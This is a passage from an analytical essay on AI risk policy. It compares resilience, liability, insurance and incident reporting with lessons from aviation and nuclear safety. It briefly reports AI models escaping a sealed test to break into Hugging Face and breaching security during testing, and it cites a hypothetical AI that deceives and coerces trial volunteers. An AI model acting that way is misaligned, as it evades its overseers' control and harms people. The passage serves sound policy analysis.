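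Even a company that would have to pay for the harm has little reason to act if nobody can trace the harm to its product. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. People can usually tell when a faulty vehicle has caused a crash, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media has done, so companies have felt less pressure to change.

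Failures in interdependent systems can be obvious or hard to detect. CrowdStrike could not deny that its update had crashed millions of computers. But if a shared AI model gave slightly worse advice to thousands of doctors, each hospital would see only a few more bad outcomes than usual, and might never connect them with the model.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned Wildavsky's reasoning into a rule for governments. He has said that *Searching for Safety* inspired his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Thierer argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should first have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, people can deal with other problems as they arise.

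Wildavsky was mainly concerned with how a society should divide its resources between preventing harm and recovering from it. Thierer's rule is about who has the burden of proof. That matters most for a technology with no record, because neither its inventors nor its critics can prove much about it. The technology will be blocked if inventors have to show that it is safe, and will go ahead if critics have to show that it is dangerous.

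Thierer accepts that some precaution may be necessary where the threatened harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. These conditions are hard to apply to a new system, because a failure could be irreversible and catastrophic but neither tangible nor immediate until it happened. A strict reading of the exception would exclude such a failure, while a loose one would let any frightening story justify a ban.

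Interdependence also makes the freedom to experiment harder to defend, because it can expose people to risks they haven't chosen. Someone who tries a new phone app mostly risks their own time, but a contractor who installs a new device in the national air traffic network is also experimenting on every passenger and airline that depends on it.

### Resilience prepared in advance

Narayanan and Kapoor share Hanson's doubts about prediction. They think AI risk has neither comparable past events to count, as car insurers have with accidents, nor a precise model for calculating the odds, as poker players have. Experts' estimates of the risk often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

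Their answer is resilience, by which they mean acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. They divide the measures into four groups.

| Aim | Examples | If AI becomes very hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of society | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build knowledge and skills | Research on risks, transparency from developers, technical experts in government | Still useful |
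| Detect and defend against harm | Early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spread AI and power more widely | Publicly released models, several regulators instead of one | Could make matters worse |

They recommend the last group cautiously, with readiness to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Hanson about when to spend money on AI risks. All three oppose holding AI back because of dangers that nobody can yet describe well. But Hanson would save most of the money until serious problems appear, while Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend some of it now, since an early warning system is useless if bought after the disaster.

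They also differ on why change might be gradual. Hanson mainly cites competition and the small steps of past innovation. Narayanan and Kapoor partly credit regulators, such as the US agency that approves medical devices, with slowing the use of new methods where mistakes could be serious. If they are right, removing such regulation, as Thierer's default might require, would leave people less time to learn.

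Their case against restricting AI to a few companies resembles Wildavsky's case against relying on one source of energy. If many products use the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit them all, as the makers of computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Having more suppliers would reduce that danger but would help less with ordinary mistakes, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

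Learning after the fact is most vulnerable where it depends on slow adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. They added that regulation would be harder if adoption became too fast for regulators to intervene in time, and called the speed of adoption a key thing to watch. Pendleton and colleagues' account of AI in critical infrastructure suggests that such rapid adoption has begun.

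*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's policies, arguing that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Yet it grants that the policies may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is unusually dangerous, slowing the development of defences against it would be especially risky. People can therefore support many of these policies without agreeing about what AI will become.

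Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on rapid progress in the sequel, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace of social change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk and say it must become central.

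Kapoor and colleagues also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, so that people get early warning of its effects. This is a form of anticipation, but it aims to detect approaching danger rather than ban anything in advance.

### Three positions under one name

People who say that society should learn from failures as they happen may mean any of three things. Society could do nothing until harm occurs. It could prepare to respond, with backups and trained staff, but not try to prevent the failure. Or it could deploy a system gradually, so that its first failures affect few people.

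All of these writers recommend some action. Hanson comes closest to recommending no public spending, but he expects companies to test their products and would keep a small group thinking about the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual deployment and want governments to prepare. Wildavsky combined general reserves with many small trials.

The arguments for waiting support the three positions to different degrees. The high cost of prevention is a reason to prefer any of the three to a ban. The need for experience with real systems mainly supports gradual deployment. The argument that money will buy more later supports doing nothing over paying for preparations now.

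An example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose 40 hospitals adopt an AI tool that recommends drug doses, and each uses it for 1,000 patients a month. A hidden fault harms one patient in 2,000. Staff become suspicious after the third case and take a month to find the fault while still using the tool. If they have not prepared, they need another month to go back to setting doses by hand.

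| Position | How the hospitals start | Patients harmed | Time until staff find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing until harm occurs | All 40 at once, no preparation | About 43 | About 5 weeks |
| Prepare to respond | All 40 at once, ready to return to the old method | About 23 | About 5 weeks |
| Deploy gradually | One hospital first, no preparation | About 4 | About 7 months |

In each case, three patients are harmed before anyone suspects the tool. The cases differ in how many are harmed afterwards, while staff look for the fault and return to the old method. A gradual start would save almost nobody if staff could safely switch the tool off as soon as they suspected it, and it helps most when they respond slowly.

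A gradual start also has a downside. Suppose the tool prevents a doctor's mistake from harming one patient in every 1,000. The slow start would spare 39 patients from the fault, but during the seven months of the trial, up to about 270 patients at the other 39 hospitals would be harmed by mistakes the tool could have prevented. Wildavsky's warning that delaying something new leaves existing dangers in place applies here.

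The result holds only if the fault is fairly common and its harm is limited. If the fault harmed only one patient in a million, a single hospital would wait about 83 years on average for its first case, while all 40 together would wait about two. A trial in one hospital would almost certainly not reveal the fault, and the other 39 would then adopt the tool with the fault still in it.

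## Liability and insurance as ways of learning

Hanson's case for waiting assumes that makers and users bear most of the losses from a failure and so have a reason to find its cause. When outsiders bear the losses instead, liability law is meant to give the company that reason by making it compensate the people it harms. The company should then want to know what went wrong and spend money to prevent a repeat.

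### Suing afterwards or regulating beforehand

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety rules set in advance. He identified four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well for risks that a company understands better than a regulator, because it lets the company choose its own precautions. CrowdStrike, for example, knew its own software better than a regulator could. But a systemic failure may come from the way several companies' products interact, and then neither the companies nor the regulator may know about the danger.

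The ability to pay counts against liability, since one failure can harm so many people that the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

Victims are also often unlikely to sue. If an outage costs a million people £100 each and a claim costs £500 to bring, nobody has reason to sue alone, although the total harm is £100 million. Victims can sometimes share the cost by suing as a group, but they still have to show what caused their loss. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that it can be hard to prove whether AI played a part in a cyberattack.

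Liability costs less to administer than inspection while nothing goes wrong, because inspectors must be paid every year and courts have work only after an accident. A widespread failure can use up much of that saving. Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack and settled only in January 2024.

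In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that regulation falls short because regulators lack information, and liability falls short because injurers may escape a suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone. This is a reason to take some precautions against systemic failures in advance, in addition to learning from lawsuits afterwards.

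### The injurer who cannot pay

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion.

| Harm if the failure happens | Expected harm at a 1% chance | Most the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
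| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

If the firm spent $5 billion to remove the $10 trillion risk, society would gain $95 billion on average, but the firm's owners would be $4 billion worse off. They would also gain nothing by cutting the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, which would save others $90 billion on average but leave the firm's expected payment unchanged. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to keep the harm from getting worse.

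Managers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, since they would suffer from it too. Weil agrees in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), but says their loss would still be orders of magnitude smaller than the world's.

### Compulsory insurance

In *Foom Liability*, Hanson proposes liability rules for "foom", a sudden leap in an AI's power. He would hold developers strictly liable, as the law already does for harm caused by dynamite and pet tigers, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. He would also add damages where an injurer might otherwise escape paying, and require insurance where the harm could exceed the injurer's wealth.

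An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to inspect the developer's work before anything goes wrong. Weil also wants compulsory insurance, partly because some developers do not believe AI is very dangerous. A regulator would decide how much cover each system needs, and the developer could release the system only after finding an insurer willing to provide that cover at an affordable price.

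Hanson's position therefore involves more than waiting, because the insurer has to estimate the danger in advance, even if it bases that estimate on earlier failures.

The insurance available is small compared with the possible harms. Weil told Filan that policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. In the example above, $10 billion of cover would raise the expected payment from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. Covering the full $10 trillion would cost at least $100 billion in premiums, as much as the firm is worth, so requiring it would amount to a ban.

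One reader replied to Hanson on the forum LessWrong in a post also called *Foom Liability*. The reader at first thought the idea amounted to a near-total ban, but later preferred it to a pause and suggested that the most ambitious AI companies should carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Insurance for $100 billion would raise the example firm's expected payment to $2 billion, still only 2% of the expected harm.

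Insurers also vary in how much safety they demand. In 1959, American car insurers set up an institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Cyber insurers did much worse, according to a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that Allen describes. They competed on price, set only superficial security requirements for their clients and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance the attackers.

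### Damages for near misses

Nobody could sue after human extinction or collect $10 trillion from a bankrupt firm. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes that courts use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the actual harm, to charge companies for catastrophes they risked but did not cause.

Weil's example is an AI that has to recruit volunteers for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and a few hundred become ill and sue. The jury would compensate them, then judge how likely the system had seemed, at release, to do something far worse, and the developer would pay for that risk as well.

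The necessary award depends on how likely a near miss is. Suppose the $100 billion firm runs a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and a 50% chance of causing a smaller harm that leads to a suit. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, of which the firm expects to pay only $10 million. An award of about $2 billion after the near miss would make up the difference, and the firm could afford it.

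With the original 1% chance of catastrophe, the award would have to be almost $200 billion, twice what the firm is worth. If a court took everything the firm had, the firm's expected payment would rise to about $50 billion, which is far more than $1 billion but only half the expected harm. Weil's method therefore works fully only when the risk of catastrophe is already fairly small and near misses are likely.

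Near misses may be rare if a dangerous AI behaves well until it causes a catastrophe. Weil concedes that if some kinds of catastrophe come without near misses, people will need other policies to prevent those catastrophes.

Companies might also prevent the minor failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes that the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Even then, a company that could owe billions for a near miss has a strong reason to conceal it, which would keep others from learning from it.

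Jurors would have to quantify a danger that experts disagree about enormously. Weil thinks large errors in individual awards are acceptable as long as the awards are about right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. Hanson would limit jurors' discretion with a formula that raises damages according to how many features of a runaway AI were present. Weil considers the formula arbitrary because it weights every feature equally and many of them are matters of degree.

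The largest obstacle may be the law. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil does not expect them to drop that requirement, although legislatures could. Courts have not even adopted a simpler proposal that Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky made decades ago, to award higher damages when an injurer was more likely to escape a suit. If only one injurer in ten had to pay, that one would pay ten times the harm.

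*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) disagrees with some critics who want tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, to serve mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI. Liability does not require a government to know which precautions work, and Weil doubts that Congress would choose them well. This is a good reason to keep liability alongside regulation, but it does not solve the problem of firms that cannot pay damages.

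### Losses that come all at once

Insurance depends on most clients having no claim in any given year. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer will pay about 100 claims a year and almost never more than 150. A premium a little above $10,000 per client covers this.

Now suppose the clients all depend on one AI model, which fails them all in one year out of 100. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but it comes as a single $10 billion bill that would take about a century of premiums to pay. The insurer also learns very little in the meantime. There is a 90% chance that a decade will pass without a claim, which could make even a much lower premium look safe.

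Insurers normally pass part of such a risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers and spread losses across industries and countries. This helps when an earthquake hits one region, but the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns, in a report described in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, that flaws in widely used AI models could cause losses in many industries and countries at once.

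The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability. According to Allen, it failed three outright. One problem was that possible losses have no clear limit, and another was that insurers cannot see how clients use AI.

### How insurers responded in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers prepared to withdraw cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The other two remove only part of this cover.

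Allen reports that more than 60 groups of insurers had filed to adopt AI exclusions by September 2026, and that state officials had approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client could lose cover because of an allegation alone. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

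These filings mostly show what insurers are allowed to do rather than what they have done. The insurer AIG obtained permission to exclude AI from coverage but said it had no current plans to do so. A lawyer who advises on insurance disputes told Jergler in July that nobody would know how widely insurers used the exclusions until clients renewed their policies.

Some insurers sell cover for AI, but in small amounts. Two specialist firms offer up to $25 million and $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. In 2026, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

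Other AI losses fall under older policies that do not mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a mixture of explicit cover, silent cover and exclusion. An industry report of July 2026 estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in unpriced silent cover. An insurer that has not priced a risk is unlikely to have asked its clients to reduce it.

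Cyber insurers face a similar problem with attacks that hit many clients at once. Gallagher Re estimated that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Many organisations may therefore be attacked before they can install a fix. Insurers had also assumed that sophisticated attacks were expensive to carry out, but AI agents could change that.

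In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An insurance policy may not cover such a break-in if it covers only the actions of "users" and defines them as employees and contractors. The Insurance Services Office was already drafting exclusions for AI agents. Allen notes that the break-ins that summer caused no substantial harm, and that the cyber insurance market has coped with fast-moving threats before.

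Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect AI insurance to grow like cyber insurance, which started small and became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and insurers learned to price it from large breaches that mostly struck one company at a time. The forecast is therefore more convincing for ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot promising a customer the wrong discount, than for a fault that harms every user of a model at once.

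Governments have helped cover such losses where private insurers would not do so alone. Under a 1957 US law, each nuclear operator buys private insurance, all operators share the cost of a larger accident, and the government provides further backing. The July 2026 industry report outlines a similar scheme for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and a shared fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. The fund would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety, but it would cover less than 1% of a $10 trillion loss.

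### Fault among interacting systems

Victims also need to know whom to sue. Suppose one company builds a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it, and a court finds them 60%, 30% and 10% responsible for $10 million of harm. If the first company is bankrupt, some states let the victims collect the full $10 million from either of the others. In other states, each company owes only its own share, so the victims get $4 million.

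Dividing responsibility is harder when systems interact. To prove negligence, a victim usually has to name a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take. If the harm came only from the way the systems interacted, there may be no such precaution. The companies involved in the air traffic outage of 2026 could not agree on whose equipment was at fault.

Many legal scholars favour strict liability for AI because negligence is hard to prove. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that their argument leaves out the cost of insurance. Strict liability also does not settle who caused the harm. If two firms' trading programs react to each other and crash a market, each firm can truthfully say that the crash would not have happened without the other's program.

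Contracts shift the cost of failures again. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. A clinic that pays $20,000 a year and loses $2 million through a fault in the model could recover 1% of its loss. This fits Hanson's premise, since he counts customers among those who pay for failures. But the clinic cannot repair the model, and the limit gives OpenAI less reason to repair it.

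Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. After the break-in, it asked OpenAI for a full log of what the AI agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for shared defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by early September, according to Allen. The log could help other companies defend themselves, but they have no obvious way to make OpenAI hand it over.

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose such records, but most of the lesson may be lost if the two sides settle. EconoFact notes that Anthropic's copyright settlement left the underlying legal question open. Merck and its insurers settled one day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear their case.

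## What learning from failure requires

Learning from a failure requires people to get six steps right, and knowing the cause is only part of that. A company that settles a lawsuit and keeps its records private may know exactly what went wrong, while everyone else remains exposed to the same fault. A hospital pump that sometimes gives a double dose of a drug illustrates the six steps.

1. *Survive the failure.* The patient may die, but the hospital and the manufacturer must still be there to correct the pump.
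2. *Notice it.* A nurse has to see that the dose was wrong, and not put the patient's reaction down to illness.
3. *Report it.* The nurse has to tell someone who can act, even at the risk of blame.
4. *Find the cause.* Engineers have to discover, say, that a worn key sometimes registers twice.
5. *Change the system.* The manufacturer has to replace the key, because telling nurses to be careful will not stop it from wearing out.
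6. *Spread the change in time.* Every hospital with the pump needs the new key before the next double dose.

If each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six succeed only about 53% of the time. To learn from 90% of failures, people would have to get each step right more than 98% of the time.

Learning from a failure also has to be quick, and a product that spreads fast leaves less time for it. Suppose a fault in a pump occurs at random about once a year across all the hospitals that use it, and the repair arrives three months after a failure. The chance that the fault recurs before then is about 22%. If twice as many hospitals use the pump, the chance rises to about 39%.

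### Aviation

Airlines have the best-known record of learning from accidents. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that a passenger's risk of death per boarding on commercial flights worldwide fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk halved about every nine years.

Better engines, radar and weather forecasts explain some of this, so the figures do not measure learning alone. But aviation has arrangements for most of the steps. Flight recorders preserve evidence when nobody survives. International rules require investigators to look for ways to prevent future accidents, not for someone to blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the transportation department since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA. Lawyers cannot use the board's accident reports as evidence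 in a suit for damages. The FAA can order every airline to make a repair.

The United States built its confidential reporting system for aviation after a crash in which one airline's crew repeated another's mistake. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a ridge near Washington's Dulles airport. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

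The FAA set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots had reason to distrust an agency that could also punish them. In 1976, NASA took over as a neutral go-between. It removes names before passing reports on, and the FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. NASA has received well over a million reports.

Airlines also have favourable conditions for learning. They make more than 30 million flights a year, many in aircraft of the same type, so rare faults appear fairly soon. Even after a terrible crash, the rest of the industry is still able to investigate it.

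### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so a program called MCAS kept pushing it down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had not described the program in the pilots' manual.

Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. They switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, and landed safely. But their log entry left out the most alarming symptoms and how they had dealt with them. Mechanics worked on the problems the crew had reported and cleared the aircraft to fly.

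Investigators recovered the flight data within days of the crash, and Boeing and the FAA saw that MCAS had played a part. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor. In an internal analysis in December, the FAA estimated that without a repair, the flaw would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

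On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, MCAS responded to another false sensor reading on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The plane crashed, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators, the pilots switched off the motor but were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX. The FAA let it return after 20 months, with software that compares both sensors.

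The industry had survived the first failure, noticed it and largely found its cause. It then relied on a warning to pilots until the repair was ready. The FAA knew that another crash was likely eventually, but misjudged how well the warning would work in the meantime. Good investigative institutions are therefore not enough if nobody will take an unsafe system out of use until it is fixed.

The aircraft's second sensor gave no protection because of how Boeing had connected it. Other aircraft have had similar hidden weaknesses. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents involving automation. The researchers found that complicated automation can hide connections that turn intended backups into a single point of failure. Automated systems can also hide one another's faults, making them harder for a crew to notice.

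### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry missed an early warning of the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, they had time to find the open valve before it did serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The operators there made the same mistake.

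After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators made it much easier to learn from one another. Within nine months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, sets training standards and tells every operator about failures at other plants. Plants began to train staff on simulators of their own control rooms. The federal regulator expanded its programme of resident inspectors until each plant had at least two.

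Operators also rewrote their emergency procedures, which had required them to work out what had broken before responding. The new procedures set out how to respond to what operators could observe, such as falling pressure, whatever the cause. This helps with the unforeseen combinations of faults that worried Perrow.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per nuclear reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. Operators had a strong reason to help one another, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this shared risk.

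The improvement did not prevent every lapse. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining of less than a centimetre to hold back the cooling water.

### Do organisations learn more from failure than from success?

Rocket launches are a convenient way to test whether organisations learn from failure, because they happen one at a time and a failure is hard to hide. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied orbital launches between 1957 and 2004. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that lessons from failures faded more slowly. The more launches an organisation had lost, the more likely its next one was to succeed. How much it learned also depended on its earlier experience and the size of the failure.

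The result is less certain than it sounds. Suppose a company that never learns makes ten launches, and three fail by chance. Every launch after the third failure succeeds, because only three of the ten fail. Someone who compares the company's earlier and later launches could mistake this for learning. Organisations that fail badly may also give up, which leaves the more capable ones in the later data. Researchers have to correct for both effects.

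According to *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, studies of records mostly find that organisations learn from failure, but researchers who interview managers and staff see so many obstacles that almost any learning surprises them.

People may find it harder to learn from their own failures than from other people's. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations with a new technique. Surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. The researchers suggest that this is because people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck. If so, organisations should be especially careful to share failures with people who had no part in them.

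None of this makes large failures desirable. Madsen himself recommends learning from smaller and cheaper mistakes, according to Morgan, in *Learning From Failed Attempts*.

### Near misses

A near miss gives people evidence of a danger without the disaster, but they can take it as either a warning or reassurance. A driver who narrowly avoids hitting a child may slow down in future, or may conclude that their reactions are fast enough to prevent an accident.

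According to high reliability theory, some organisations consistently draw the first kind of lesson. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which ran hazardous operations with few serious accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy report that writers in this tradition attribute this record to constant training, backups and a culture of vigilance. Leaders in these organisations set common goals but let people on the spot make decisions, which is one answer to Perrow's dilemma about who should be in charge.

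A well-known story from the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson shows how an organization can reward people for reporting their own mistakes. A sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could suck it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on shore until the crew found the tool, and the next day its officers publicly commended the sailor.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory against the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses in an organisation that had looked very reliable because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. He also found that officers often played down near misses because an honest report could damage careers or embarrass the service. Secrecy kept other units from learning what had happened.

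In November 1979, someone ran a training scenario on a live warning computer, and screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The military then moved such testing to a separate site. Seven months later, a faulty 46-cent chip caused more false warnings of an attack. The military had corrected the particular mistake, but the warning system could still produce a convincing false alarm. Each time, officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. This is evidence on both sides of whether people can learn from such failures, because the checks worked but were needed again within months.

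The two accounts are based on evidence chosen in different ways. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky, while Sagan searched secret archives for trouble and found it. His evidence is still a serious problem for the optimistic view, because it shows that an organisation can have a good record while learning poorly.

Experiments support this. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. Participants rated the manager almost as highly when the mission avoided disaster only by luck as when it simply succeeded. In related tests, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

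Foam had struck the space shuttle on many flights, and NASA managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance matter. In 2003, foam damage destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Within months, investigators had examined 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

Even aviation can record near misses without learning from them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 cases they had been much closer. Nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on these records.

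The disagreement between high reliability theory and Perrow's theory may be partly about time. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a proposal to reconcile them, in which an organisation starts with strict procedures and has few accidents. That good record can encourage people to gradually take shortcuts that seem harmless, so that when an emergency suddenly requires the original discipline, they no longer have it.

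### How little a clean record proves

A record without failures is weak evidence of safety even if nobody becomes complacent. If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a reasonable upper limit on p of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still consistent with them |
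|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Three hundred safe trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%. Before the grounding of November 2026, L3Harris had installed 68 devices without trouble, but that record could not rule out a failure rate of about 4%. There has been no accidental nuclear war since a second country acquired nuclear weapons in 1949. If each year counts as a trial, that record is consistent with a risk of almost 4% a year.

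Estimating a failure rate from a record without failures requires counting independent trials, and shared components reduce their number. Suppose 300 hospitals use the same software for ten days without a failure. This record counts as 3,000 trials for a fault that strikes one hospital at a time, so each hospital's failure rate is probably below 0.1% a day. It counts as only ten trials for a fault that strikes all of them at once, so the daily risk could be as high as 26%.

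The trials also have to resemble later use, which is why CrowdStrike's earlier successful updates were poor evidence about the faulty one.

Past losses can also mislead if harm has a heavy tail, as it does in the cascade model when R is close to 1. Suppose 1,000 typical outages cost the following amounts.

| Cost of each outage | Number of outages | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 900 | £900 million |
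| £10 million | 90 | £900 million |
| £100 million | 9 | £900 million |
| £1 billion | 1 | £1 billion |

The average cost is £3.7 million, and just over half of the total comes from the ten largest outages. An insurer that has seen 50 outages has a 60% chance of having seen none that large. It would then estimate an average of about £1.8 million from its records, half the true figure. The most expensive outage so far would also be a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

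### Reporting AI failures

Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, but public databases of AI failures depend largely on what journalists hear about. Williams and Yampolskiy examined one such database in 2021 and judged that eight of its 92 incidents involved malice. The OECD now also monitors incidents. Its entry on *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers events that began in April but were unknown to outsiders until the company disclosed them in July.

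Governments have begun to require companies to report incidents directly to them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, as Brookings explains. New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has also passed an incident-reporting law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three states.

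The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents. A voluntary code sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

A short reporting deadline achieves little for events that the law does not count as incidents. According to the California Assembly, the state's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from their bill before passing it, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. That limit excludes many near misses, which offer lessons without the harm.

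### The test incidents of 2026

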